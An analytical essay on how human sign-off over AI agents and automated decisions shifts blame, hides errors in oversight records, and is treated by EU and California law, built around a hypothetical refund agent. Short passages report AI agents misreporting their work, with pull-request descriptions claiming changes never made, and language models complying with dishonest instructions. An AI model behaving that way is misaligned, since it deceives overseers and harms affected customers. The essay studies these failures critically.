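*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in Vasquez's situation. That would be a stronger defence if she had been watching the road and the car had demanded help at the last second. She had a clear task and a brake pedal, and the NTSB thought she would have had enough time to respond, so she deserved some blame. She became a crumple zone because only she was prosecuted, although Uber had designed a monotonous job that people predictably do badly, removed the second person from the car and switched off a braking system that might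 have compensated.

A reviewer who gets 2.5 minutes for a six-minute case has a better excuse than Vasquez did.

### How observers divide blame

The police chief's early reaction fits a pattern psychologists have found in experiments. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), gave people stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup that could override the main driver, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as when the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less.

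People aren't generally lenient towards machines. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Liu and Du asked a total of 1,045 participants across four experiments to judge crashes caused either by a car's automation or by its human driver. Participants judged those caused by automation more harshly and assigned more blame to the automation and its creators.

The two findings are compatible if people blame a machine heavily when it fails alone but less when a person also failed. Requiring approval would then reduce the blame on the agent for almost all of its mistakes, because a reviewer would also have let them through. If the refund agent had paid the €640 by itself, the customer and the press would probably have blamed the company's software. Because a reviewer approved the payment, they could also blame the reviewer.

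The software's advice also affects how people judge the reviewer. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a diagnosis. Among those who read about a missed brain bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed. The figure was 50 per cent if the AI had also missed it and 56 per cent if the radiologist had used no AI. A reviewer who cares about being sued therefore has a reason to follow the software's warnings even when she thinks they are wrong, since she is more likely to lose a lawsuit over a mistake if the software had warned her.

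All these participants reacted to short hypothetical cases in which the researchers told them what each party had done. Real juries hear days of evidence and argument, and companies often have to find out who erred.

### Six buttons, or one

Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) studied how reviewers themselves feel by putting people in charge of a simulated delivery drone. They recruited 280 participants online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. After 30 seconds, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

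A simulated AI system limited which actions participants could choose. One group could select any of the six actions, while the others could select only four, two or one, with the rest greyed out. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available, so participants with a single option only had to click it. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced at least one failure before they rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

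Faas and colleagues found that participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six. They found no significant difference among the other three groups. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others.

| What differed between the groups | H | Main result |
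|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | Lower with one action than with two, four or six |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | One action differed from six |
| The developer's responsibility | Not significant | No difference found |
| Sense of having caused the crash | 58.58 | Weaker without a choice |
| Sense of having understood or foreseen it | 18.56 | Weaker without a choice |
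| Correct decisions in the first nine videos | 128.88 | More with one action than with two, four or six |

The paper is inconsistent about the AI system's responsibility. According to the abstract, participants' judgements of it did not change between conditions, but the results section reports a significant effect (H = 11.35, p < .01). It is also unclear whether people held the AI more or less responsible with one action than with six, because the results section describes these judgements as having "varied more" with one. The effect was small in any case. The groups account for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers about the AI's responsibility, compared with 36 per cent for the participants' own (calculated as H divided by the number of participants minus one).

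The counts of rejected actions don't match either. Participants rejected all the available actions 22, 11, 6 and 11 times across the four conditions, which makes 50, but the discussion gives 44. Both passages also use a total of 2,800 decisions, ten for each of the 280 people recruited, but 274 people would have made 2,740. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, since rejections were rare on either count.

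The main finding is harder to interpret. The participants with one button had almost no control over the drone, so their lower sense of responsibility was largely accurate and not necessarily an excuse.

The results for the other three groups are harder to explain. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, however many buttons they had, yet people with two options felt more responsible for it than people with one. For the last video, participants seem to have felt responsible when they appeared to have a meaningful choice, although Faas and colleagues conclude that they felt responsible only when they actually had one. The researchers warn that designers might be tempted to add pseudo-choices, and their experiment suggests that this could work. A company could add a "refuse" button that never stops a payment, and its reviewers might feel responsible for refunds they cannot influence.

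Earlier crashes could also explain the result. In the first nine videos, participants with one button would have crashed only if they failed to click it, while many of the others chose wrongly and crashed. When asked about "the crash", those who had crashed earlier may have been thinking partly of crashes that were their fault. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of having a choice. It also found no significant difference among two, four and six options, but with only about 70 people per group, it could have missed a modest one.

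Cutting the options from six to two didn't measurably improve decisions, perhaps because participants with two buttons still faced the most tempting mistake. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that when the researchers removed options, they kept the wrong answers that people had chosen most often in a previous study. The AI improved accuracy only when it left participants nothing to decide, so it's unclear what they contributed.

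The earlier paper also reports that participants with one button felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and that these effects grew during the roughly 40-minute session. A reviewer who clicks "approve" all day for years might be affected much more, or might get used to it.

Feeling responsible may not be enough to make people intervene. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of drivers' willingness to take over from a self-driving car. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, but the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware of the situation. Their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. Similarly, a reviewer may sincerely accept responsibility for every refund and still stop looking at them because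 the agent is usually right.

### Delegating a decision to avoid blame

The reviewer risks being blamed. The people above her have a reason to want her there, because people who hand over a decision can avoid blame for it.

Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with money in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In each group of four, one player could split the money equally, with five points each, or unequally, with nine points each for himself and a second player and one point each for the other two. He could also let the second player choose. In some versions, one of the other two players could then pay to punish others in the group.

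When the first player made the unfair choice himself, the recipients mostly punished him. When he delegated and the second player made the same choice, they mostly punished the second player, even though the first could easily have made the fair choice himself. The first players seem to have expected this, since 17 per cent delegated when nobody could punish them and 55 per cent when punishment was possible.

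The second player in this game was free to choose the equal split, so punishing him was reasonable. A reviewer who has six minutes and the full file also has a real choice. The experiment didn't test whether people would punish a delegate who had none. If they would, giving a reviewer a decision without enough time to make it can protect the company from blame, even if no one planned it that way.

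People can also delegate to a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number, but only between 12 and 16 per cent were when they just set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

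Setting a goal lets people get a dishonest result without asking for one. At the appliance company, few managers would write the rule "offer €199 to customers who are owed €460", but many more might tell the agent to keep refund costs down and not ask how. Köbis and colleagues measured cheating, not guilt, so a weaker sense of responsibility is only a likely explanation for the cheating. Their participants also kept the profits, whereas a salaried reviewer usually gains nothing from a wrong refund. The result therefore applies more directly to managers with a budget to meet than to reviewers.

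In further experiments that gave humans and language models instructions to cheat, the models were far more likely to carry out the fully dishonest ones. Newer models may behave differently. But a manager who gives a dishonest request to an obedient agent isn't made to confront it, as they would be if an employee refused.

### A gap or an abundance

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible when a learning machine causes harm. The dispute affects what the customer can demand from the company and what the company can demand from its reviewer.

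Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it would be unfair to hold makers or operators responsible for some of what learning machines do. Normally, they are responsible for a machine's behaviour if they understand the machine well enough and can control it. But a machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot predict, so neither has enough control over the resulting behaviour. The machine can't take responsibility either, which leaves a gap.

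Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite view in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025). He thinks many people are typically responsible for harm caused by AI, and the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, develop the idea for AI agents. On their account, a person is answerable when certain others have the power to demand a justification from them, and anyone whose interests the agent's instructions should have protected has that power. A customer can still demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent picked the wrong order.

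Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. Matthias asks whom we can fairly hold responsible for something they couldn't control. Baum and colleagues defend a kind of answerability that requires no fault and doesn't by itself justify blame. So both sides could be right about the same case if several people owe an explanation but none of them deserves blame. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a serious harm must be somebody's fault, and Baum and colleagues don't claim to identify a guilty party. They also treat compensation as a separate question.

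If "approve" were the only working button on the refund screen, Matthias's conditions would excuse the reviewer, who would control nothing, but not the manager who disabled the other buttons, because that was an ordinary decision with foreseeable effects. The dishwasher case also leaves little of a responsibility gap. Anyone could have predicted that the agent would sometimes pick the wrong order, even if not this particular mix-up, and somebody chose a screen that hid such mistakes. A gap in Matthias's sense requires behaviour that no one could reasonably have anticipated or guarded against, and most failures at a review desk are more ordinary than that.

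Baum and colleagues base answerability on earlier chances to take precautions, so whether the reviewer is one of Kiener's many responsible parties depends on what she could have done beforehand. The one-button reviewer can't change the agent's instructions, the screen or the staffing, but she might have been able to tell her manager that she couldn't judge the cases, or refuse to sign off on them. If so, it's fair to ask whether she did, though how much anyone can expect of her depends on whether she would have lost her job for speaking up. If asked about the refund amount, she could answer that preventing the error was never part of her role, which leaves the customer's question to the people who designed the role.

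Both views can be misused. A company that accepts the gap can say that its agent did something nobody could have foreseen, and say no more. It can also fill the gap by hiring someone to sign, which is how Elish thinks operators come to absorb blame that can't be placed on anyone else. If instead a dozen people are answerable, a complainant will probably start with the one whose name is on the file and may never pursue the others.

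Kiener's view seems to describe most review desks better, because the people who set limits, staffing and screens are usually easy to identify. The remaining problem is the order in which to question several fully answerable parties. Baum and colleagues consider this tractable, but the Tempe case suggests it is harder than they expect. The NTSB named failures by the operator, the company, the pedestrian and the state's transport department, but Polk ruled out charges against the company before the agency had finished its investigation.

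## How records of oversight hide these transfers

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded what its software detected and when Vasquez steered. The appliance company's record of the dishwasher refund contains only the reviewer's name, the time and the word "approved". It would be the same if she had spent six minutes on the file and agreed with the agent. Managers usually look at totals rather than single entries, and totals can be even more misleading.

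### One week at the refund desk

Suppose the three reviewers together receive 72 cases an hour over a 40-hour week, or 2,880 cases, and that as many cases leave the desk that week as arrive. The last column shows what appears on the manager's dashboard.

| What happened | Cases | Reviewers' minutes | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer judged the case in six minutes | 960 | 5,760 | Closed, signed |
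| A reviewer signed after one minute | 1,440 | 1,440 | Closed, signed |
| A reviewer sent it unread to the warranty team | 300 | 0 | Closed |
| It expired under the 72-hour rule | 180 | 0 | Closed |
| Total | 2,880 | 7,200 | 100% closed, 83% signed |

Three reviewers working 40 hours each have 7,200 minutes, so they used all their time, ignoring the second or two it takes to forward a case. The dashboard accurately shows that every case is closed and that a person signed 83 per cent of them. But the reviewers resolved only 960 cases, one third of the total.

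The reviewers spent 1,440 minutes on one-minute signatures, enough time for 240 proper reviews. If they had refused to sign anything they hadn't judged, they would have served customers better, resolving 1,200 cases instead of 960, but the signed share would have dropped from 83 to 42 per cent. A manager who rewards a high signed share is therefore encouraging reviewers to decide fewer cases.

### What the entries leave out

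The log contains 2,400 signatures but doesn't show which 960 were judgements. Better security wouldn't fix this. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log can show that a record is unaltered but not what legally relevant fact it establishes. The entry for the €640 refund is authentic, but it proves only that somebody clicked.

The click may not even have controlled the payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracing a proposed action from the approval screen to the lasting change, to check whether the reviewer gets the necessary evidence and whether a rejection blocks every path to that change. The writer's own approval queue, which was meant to reserve certain decisions for humans, failed this audit.

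Forwarding a case closes it at one desk and opens it at another, usually with a new case number and a restarted waiting time. A customer who has waited since Monday is then recorded as arriving on Thursday. If the refund desk forwards 300 cases to the warranty team, the desk reports 300 closures, the team reports 300 arrivals, and neither report shows that these are the same customers.

The log records the 180 expired cases as refusals. Unless the software also stores who or what refused them, they look like refusals that a reviewer thought through. If the default rule paid late claims instead, they would look like approvals.

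Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that an agent may take many steps and give the user a short account that hides where the decisive action occurred. Such an account can still be accurate about most steps. For the dishwasher, it might read "complaint read, order found, warranty valid, refund proposed", without showing that the mistake happened in the "order found" step.

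Software teams can measure how often an agent misdescribes its work by comparing its description of a code change with the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a serious mismatch in 1.7 per cent of 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents. Of the 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions they sorted by type, about 45 per cent claimed changes that the agent had not made, and 22 per cent understated the scope of the change. Their automatic score missed 45 per cent of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample and raised some false alarms, so the true rate is uncertain. Developers accepted 115 of the 406 seriously mismatched pull requests (28 per cent), compared with 80 per cent of the others, which suggests that they often noticed something was wrong.

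Britain's Home Office has tested summaries on decisions with much higher stakes, using a language model to condense asylum interviews whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every summary before the pilot's decision-makers saw it and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The remaining summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. Decision-makers who received these summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average.

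The tool became operational in April 2026. A member of parliament asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister replied in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that decision-makers must read all the evidence anyway and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. He did not say whether specialists still check each summary. The case file could look the same whether a decision-maker saves 23 minutes because the summary helps her find her way around the transcript or because she skips pages.

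### Harm in another department's figures

The asylum system also shows how one department's backlog can shrink while another's grows. The Home Office makes the first decision on a claim, and people it refuses can appeal to a tribunal, whose figures the Ministry of Justice publishes. The summary tool did not cause this pattern, since the backlog figures mostly predate the tool.

At the end of March 2026, 48,758 people were waiting for a first decision on their UK asylum claims, the lowest number in more than six years, according to LBC's *UK asylum appeals backlog hits new record high*. But 87,450 appeals were also pending, up 72 per cent in a year. Jones (2026), in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*, reports that the number of pending appeals had reached 90,341 by the end of June.

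Even comparing the two queues understates the shift, because the Home Office counts people while the tribunal counts cases, and one case can cover a family. Quinn, in *Britain's asylum appeals backlog doubles in a year under Labour*, cites a Refugee Council estimate that the 80,333 appeals outstanding at the end of December 2025 involved about 104,000 people. At that time, 64,426 people were waiting for a first decision.

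More first decisions lead to more appeals even if every decision is sound, and the share of appeals that succeeded fell slightly over the year to March, from 43 to 40 per cent. The longer queue therefore doesn't prove that first decisions got worse. But the National Audit Office, the government's auditor, concludes in *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) that faster processing has sometimes lowered quality and that improvements in one area "have shunted problems elsewhere". It also found that no one is accountable for the whole system, and that officials still have no single identifier for following a case through the Home Office, the courts service and local authorities. The auditor had warned of this risk in an earlier report, *The asylum and protection transformation programme*.

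### What the public can see of AI agents

Outsiders face a similar problem when they try to find out how a company or research team supervises an AI agent. In August 2026, Shi and DiFranzo published an audit of 63 public documents about agents. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each document described various parts of the system around the agent.

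| What a reader might look for | Clearly visible | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A validator independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

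(In the rows for checkpoints, validators and repair, one further document fell outside the question.)

The rules for "clearly visible" were strict. A general statement that a human is in the loop counted only as partial unless the document made clear when the person steps in and for which actions. Asking the same model again did not automatically count as independent validation, and simply retrying a failed task did not count as repair.

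The totals therefore depend heavily on whether the partial descriptions in the second column count. If they do, 60 documents cover traces, 46 cover checkpoints and 29 cover a way to challenge the action. Most of the documents mention some kind of check before the agent acts, but few give enough detail to show whether it comes early enough to stop the action. The word "approved" in the refund log has roughly the same problem.

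Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that describe in detail how agents run, so the sample doesn't represent agents in general. A document qualified only if it described at least one mechanism through which an agent acts, which partly explains the high count in the first row. Researchers writing about what an agent can do also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. One person did the main coding, and no second coder checked it. Most importantly, the audit covers only public information, so it cannot show which controls companies use without disclosing them, or whether the disclosed controls work.

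### Measures that reveal a transfer

A manager who distrusts the dashboard can look at other figures, although several of them can improve without anyone deciding more cases.

The distribution of decision times is the easiest to obtain. In the invented week, the mean time per signature is three minutes, but the median is one minute. A simple chart would show a large group of cases at one minute, a smaller group at six, and none at three. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed for a decision and watching the length of the queue.

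The time recorded for a case is an unreliable measure of how carefully it was reviewed. An experienced reviewer may need only a minute for an obvious refund, and a reviewer who takes much longer may have left the case open during a break. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial leaves little doubt that the reviews were careless, but most offices will have figures that are harder to interpret.

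At the refund desk, the age of open cases shows almost nothing about which decisions people keep putting off, though it normally would, because the default rule closes every case after 72 hours and forwarding a case resets its age to zero. It is more informative to follow everyone who complained in a particular week and check where their complaints stand a month later, whichever team has the file.

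The National Audit Office tracked 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023. Its report, *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*, found that by September 2025, 35 per cent had received protection, about 9 per cent had left the country through removal, and 56 per cent had no final outcome. Even this measure depends on what counts as an outcome. The Independent's *Thousands of asylum claims unresolved after three years* (2025) reports that, among the 2,812 people in the unresolved group, 1,369 had claims categorised as "withdrawn, disqualified or suspended". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Missing asylum seekers and mounting backlogs show a system on the brink*, put the share "in limbo" at 41 per cent.

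In the invented week, 6 per cent of cases are settled by default. The manager could cut that share to zero by telling reviewers to sign anything that is about to expire. To find the time, the reviewers would have to cut the number of full reviews from 960 to 924. The signed share would rise to 90 per cent, so both shares would improve while the reviewers resolved fewer cases.

Many organisations also track the override rate, which is how often reviewers change or refuse what the software proposes. A rate of zero is a bad sign if the software is known to make mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that an operator who never overrides such software is not reviewing, even if the documented process includes a review.

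Other override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose the refund agent gets one case in ten wrong, six-minute reviews catch every error and one-minute signatures catch none. The reviewers then override 96 of the 2,400 cases they sign, or 4 per cent. Reviewers who checked every case perfectly would have the same rate if their agent got 4 per cent of cases wrong. A high rate isn't necessarily better, because the reviewers may be changing correct amounts. *Guarded Commits* (2026) therefore treats disagreement with the system as a proxy for the outcome of review, not a measure of correctness, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates.

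To interpret an override rate, the company needs a separate estimate of how often the agent is wrong. It can get one through blind re-review, in which a second reviewer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. Re-reviewing 48 of the one-minute signatures would take 288 minutes, or 4 per cent of the desk's week. If five proved wrong, the true error rate among those signatures would probably lie between 5 and 22 per cent, which is imprecise but enough to show a problem. The second reviewer needs the customer's full order history. Without it, she will miss the other dishwasher too, and the two reviewers' agreement will look like evidence that the approval was correct.

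The Home Office had quality checkers reassess a sample of the pilot's asylum decisions. They upheld similar proportions of the decisions made with and without the AI summaries, and the department concluded that the tool had not affected quality. But the evaluation omits the proportions, the sample size, and whether the checkers knew which decisions had involved the tool. Specialists had also removed the faulty summaries beforehand, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a decision-maker receives one.

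Planted test cases avoid the need for a second opinion, because the company already knows what is wrong with them. On the same assumptions as before, the reviewers would catch 40 per cent of the planted errors in cases they sign. That figure will be too high if reviewers learn to recognise the tests, or if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The company also can't plant errors that nobody has thought of, and before the dishwasher case perhaps nobody had thought of a customer with two orders for the same appliance.

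People outside the desk decide appeals, so reversals are harder to manipulate, but they arrive late. Asylum appeals took 67 weeks on average in early 2026, so the 40 per cent success rate largely reflects Home Office decisions from 2024. The National Audit Office says waiting can itself make an appeal more likely to succeed, so a reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong at the time. As with insurance claims, a low number of appeals doesn't mean there were few errors.

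Of these measures, blind re-review and planted cases are probably the hardest to do well on without judging cases properly. They also take the most time from reviewers, who are already fully occupied.

### Why the flattering record survives

The person who could order a better record is often the one it would embarrass. A manager can report that a person signed 83 per cent of refunds without having to explain anything, but if she reports that her reviewers resolved a third of them, she may have to ask for five more reviewers or a slower agent. The company's lawyers may not want the second figure recorded either, because it would show the company knew that reviewers were signing refunds they had not resolved.

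Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that when AI produces more output than people can attend to, organisations preserve the appearance of responsibility, usually by keeping a human formally in the loop. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) asks whether public agencies measure speed and productivity while ignoring a gradual loss of vigilance. Real review also creates unwelcome work, and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, observes that oversight depends on an institution's willingness to accept the burden of an override.

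These accounts of motive are plausible, but none of them measures how often organisations knowingly choose the flattering record. Often no one needs to choose it. For example, ticket software may come with only two statuses, "open" and "closed", and each team may report only on its own queue.

There is a little evidence of deliberate manipulation. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. One described colleagues making mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that people can pass an audit by temporarily falsifying records.

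The survey also supports the main objection to more detailed records, which is that they can harm workers. Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and some described staff who became less active or depressed. But of the 58 who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive. The respondents came from an online panel and described their own workplaces, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

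Recording reasons can take a lot of time. If the refund reviewers had to write one sentence of reasons for each signature, and this took 30 seconds, 2,400 signatures would take 1,200 minutes, which is a sixth of the working week, or enough time for 200 proper reviews. Hurried reviewers would probably also paste in the same sentence every time, so the log would look more convincing even though they had made fewer decisions.

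Detailed logging also raises serious privacy concerns. A log of every attachment a reviewer opens, and for how long, might expose approvals she gave without reading the material, but it also records her working day minute by minute. A manager could use it to discipline her for working too fast or too slowly. Shi and DiFranzo reject maximal logging for this reason and want limits on what organisations collect, who can see it and how long they keep it.

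Some of the missing information is about the organisation rather than the reviewer. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records from a system, which describe what happened when it was used, from records about a system, which describe how an organisation commissioned, built and runs it. The refund log contains only records from the system, so it names the reviewer but not whoever set the staffing or approved the screen. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) calls for records that allow people to examine the whole process as well as individual decisions. Recording those two management choices would not take up reviewers' time or involve monitoring them.

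Some records would even protect reviewers. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, would store the approver's identity, authority and decision, and the information they saw. Software can save that information automatically. For the reviewer who received the written warning, the best evidence that she could not have seen the mistake would be a saved copy of her screen, which showed only one dishwasher.

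## What the law assigns to the human who signs

A saved copy of the reviewer's screen could help her contest her written warning. Whether it would help anyone else depends on what the law required of the company when it assigned a person to review decisions. Some rules release a company from duties if a person takes part in a decision, so even a signature given without real review benefits the company. Other rules specify what the person must be able to do.

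### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the result.

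All of this depends on "solely". If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, so a company can escape the restriction by adding a reviewer. The cheapest reviewer is one who doesn't review. At the refund desk, one person who clicked every four seconds could sign an hour's 72 cases in under five minutes. (A refused refund may not be serious enough for Article 22. A refused loan or benefit usually is.)

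Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, a refusal signed in four seconds is still an automated decision. But a regulator couldn't tell from the refund desk's log how long the signature took.

### When a score is the decision

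A company can also argue that somebody else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman whom the courts call OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

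The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court noticed that SCHUFA's argument would leave her unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender, which had, could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), closed this gap by treating the score as the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. SCHUFA's scoring therefore came under Article 22. It was unlawful unless an exception applied, and SCHUFA had to give the people it scored meaningful information about the logic involved.

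SCHUFA's argument would have displaced responsibility onto the lender. The court instead placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had the information. It based this on the effect of the score, regardless of how the two companies described their roles.

The rule's limits are unclear, though, because the court set no threshold for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court also relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. In another case the parties may dispute that description. Even an agreed figure for how often lenders follow the score may not settle the matter because, as with override rates, a lender that nearly always follows the score may still be checking it. The judgment also didn't decide OQ's own dispute. Michalsons, a law firm, explains that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allows the scoring.

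A second ruling dealt with trade secrecy. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a person in her position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

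Both cases involved a credit agency and a separate client. Neither ruling extends the court's reasoning to a single company, though that would be a modest step. The refund agent's proposal would then count as the decision if reviewers almost always adopted it.

### Provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and addresses the quality of that oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems are high-risk. The refund agent probably isn't in this group, but a benefits office's software for assessing claims would be, because the list of high-risk areas includes access to essential services, along with employment, education and migration.

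The Act splits the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An office that builds its own software is both. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a system that allows the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
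- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

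Suppose a benefits office has the same troubles as the refund desk. The two articles cover them unevenly.

| Problem | Who controls it | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| The screen hides a relevant fact | Mostly the provider | Article 14: the reviewer can monitor the system and interpret its output |
| The reviewer cannot reject a recommendation | Both | Article 14: power to override; Article 26: authority |
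| The reviewer does not know the benefit rules | Deployer | Article 26: competence and training |
| The reviewer trusts a system that is usually right | Both | Article 14: awareness of automation bias |
| The reviewer has 2.5 minutes for a six-minute case | Deployer | Article 26: "necessary support", if that includes time |

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions caseloads, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, though it would be odd to say that a reviewer with less than half the time she needs has the necessary support. The instructions for use, which deployers must follow, are a more promising way to limit caseloads. Article 14 lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so a provider could write that no reviewer should handle more than ten cases an hour. But providers have little commercial reason to do this, because a rival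 whose instructions require fewer reviewers will look cheaper.

Laux and Ruschemeier object mainly to the fourth row, the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, because the Act places it on the provider alone. The bias occurs on the deployer's premises, and psychologists have found that it depends on motivation and the organisation of work as well as on design. They also doubt that anyone could enforce this duty. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a recommendation, an authority would generally need to know the right answer, and many of these decisions have no agreed right answer. Awareness also does little for a reviewer who already knows she is relying on the software but has no time to do anything else.

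Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" rules out two people who each rely on the other. But the Act allows EU or national law to waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a false match could do particular harm in those fields.

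None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems, including those in employment and essential services, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a benefits claimant in Europe must rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

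### Firing by software in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) forbids employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee.

On its own, that would invite people to sign without meaningful review, as Article 22 does. The Act therefore also requires employers who rely "primarily" on a system's output to direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to make the decision.

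This gives the reviewer a power that many human-in-the-loop arrangements lack. If she finds that a productivity score is misleading, her manager cannot lawfully dismiss the employee because of that score, though he could still dismiss the employee for some other reason.

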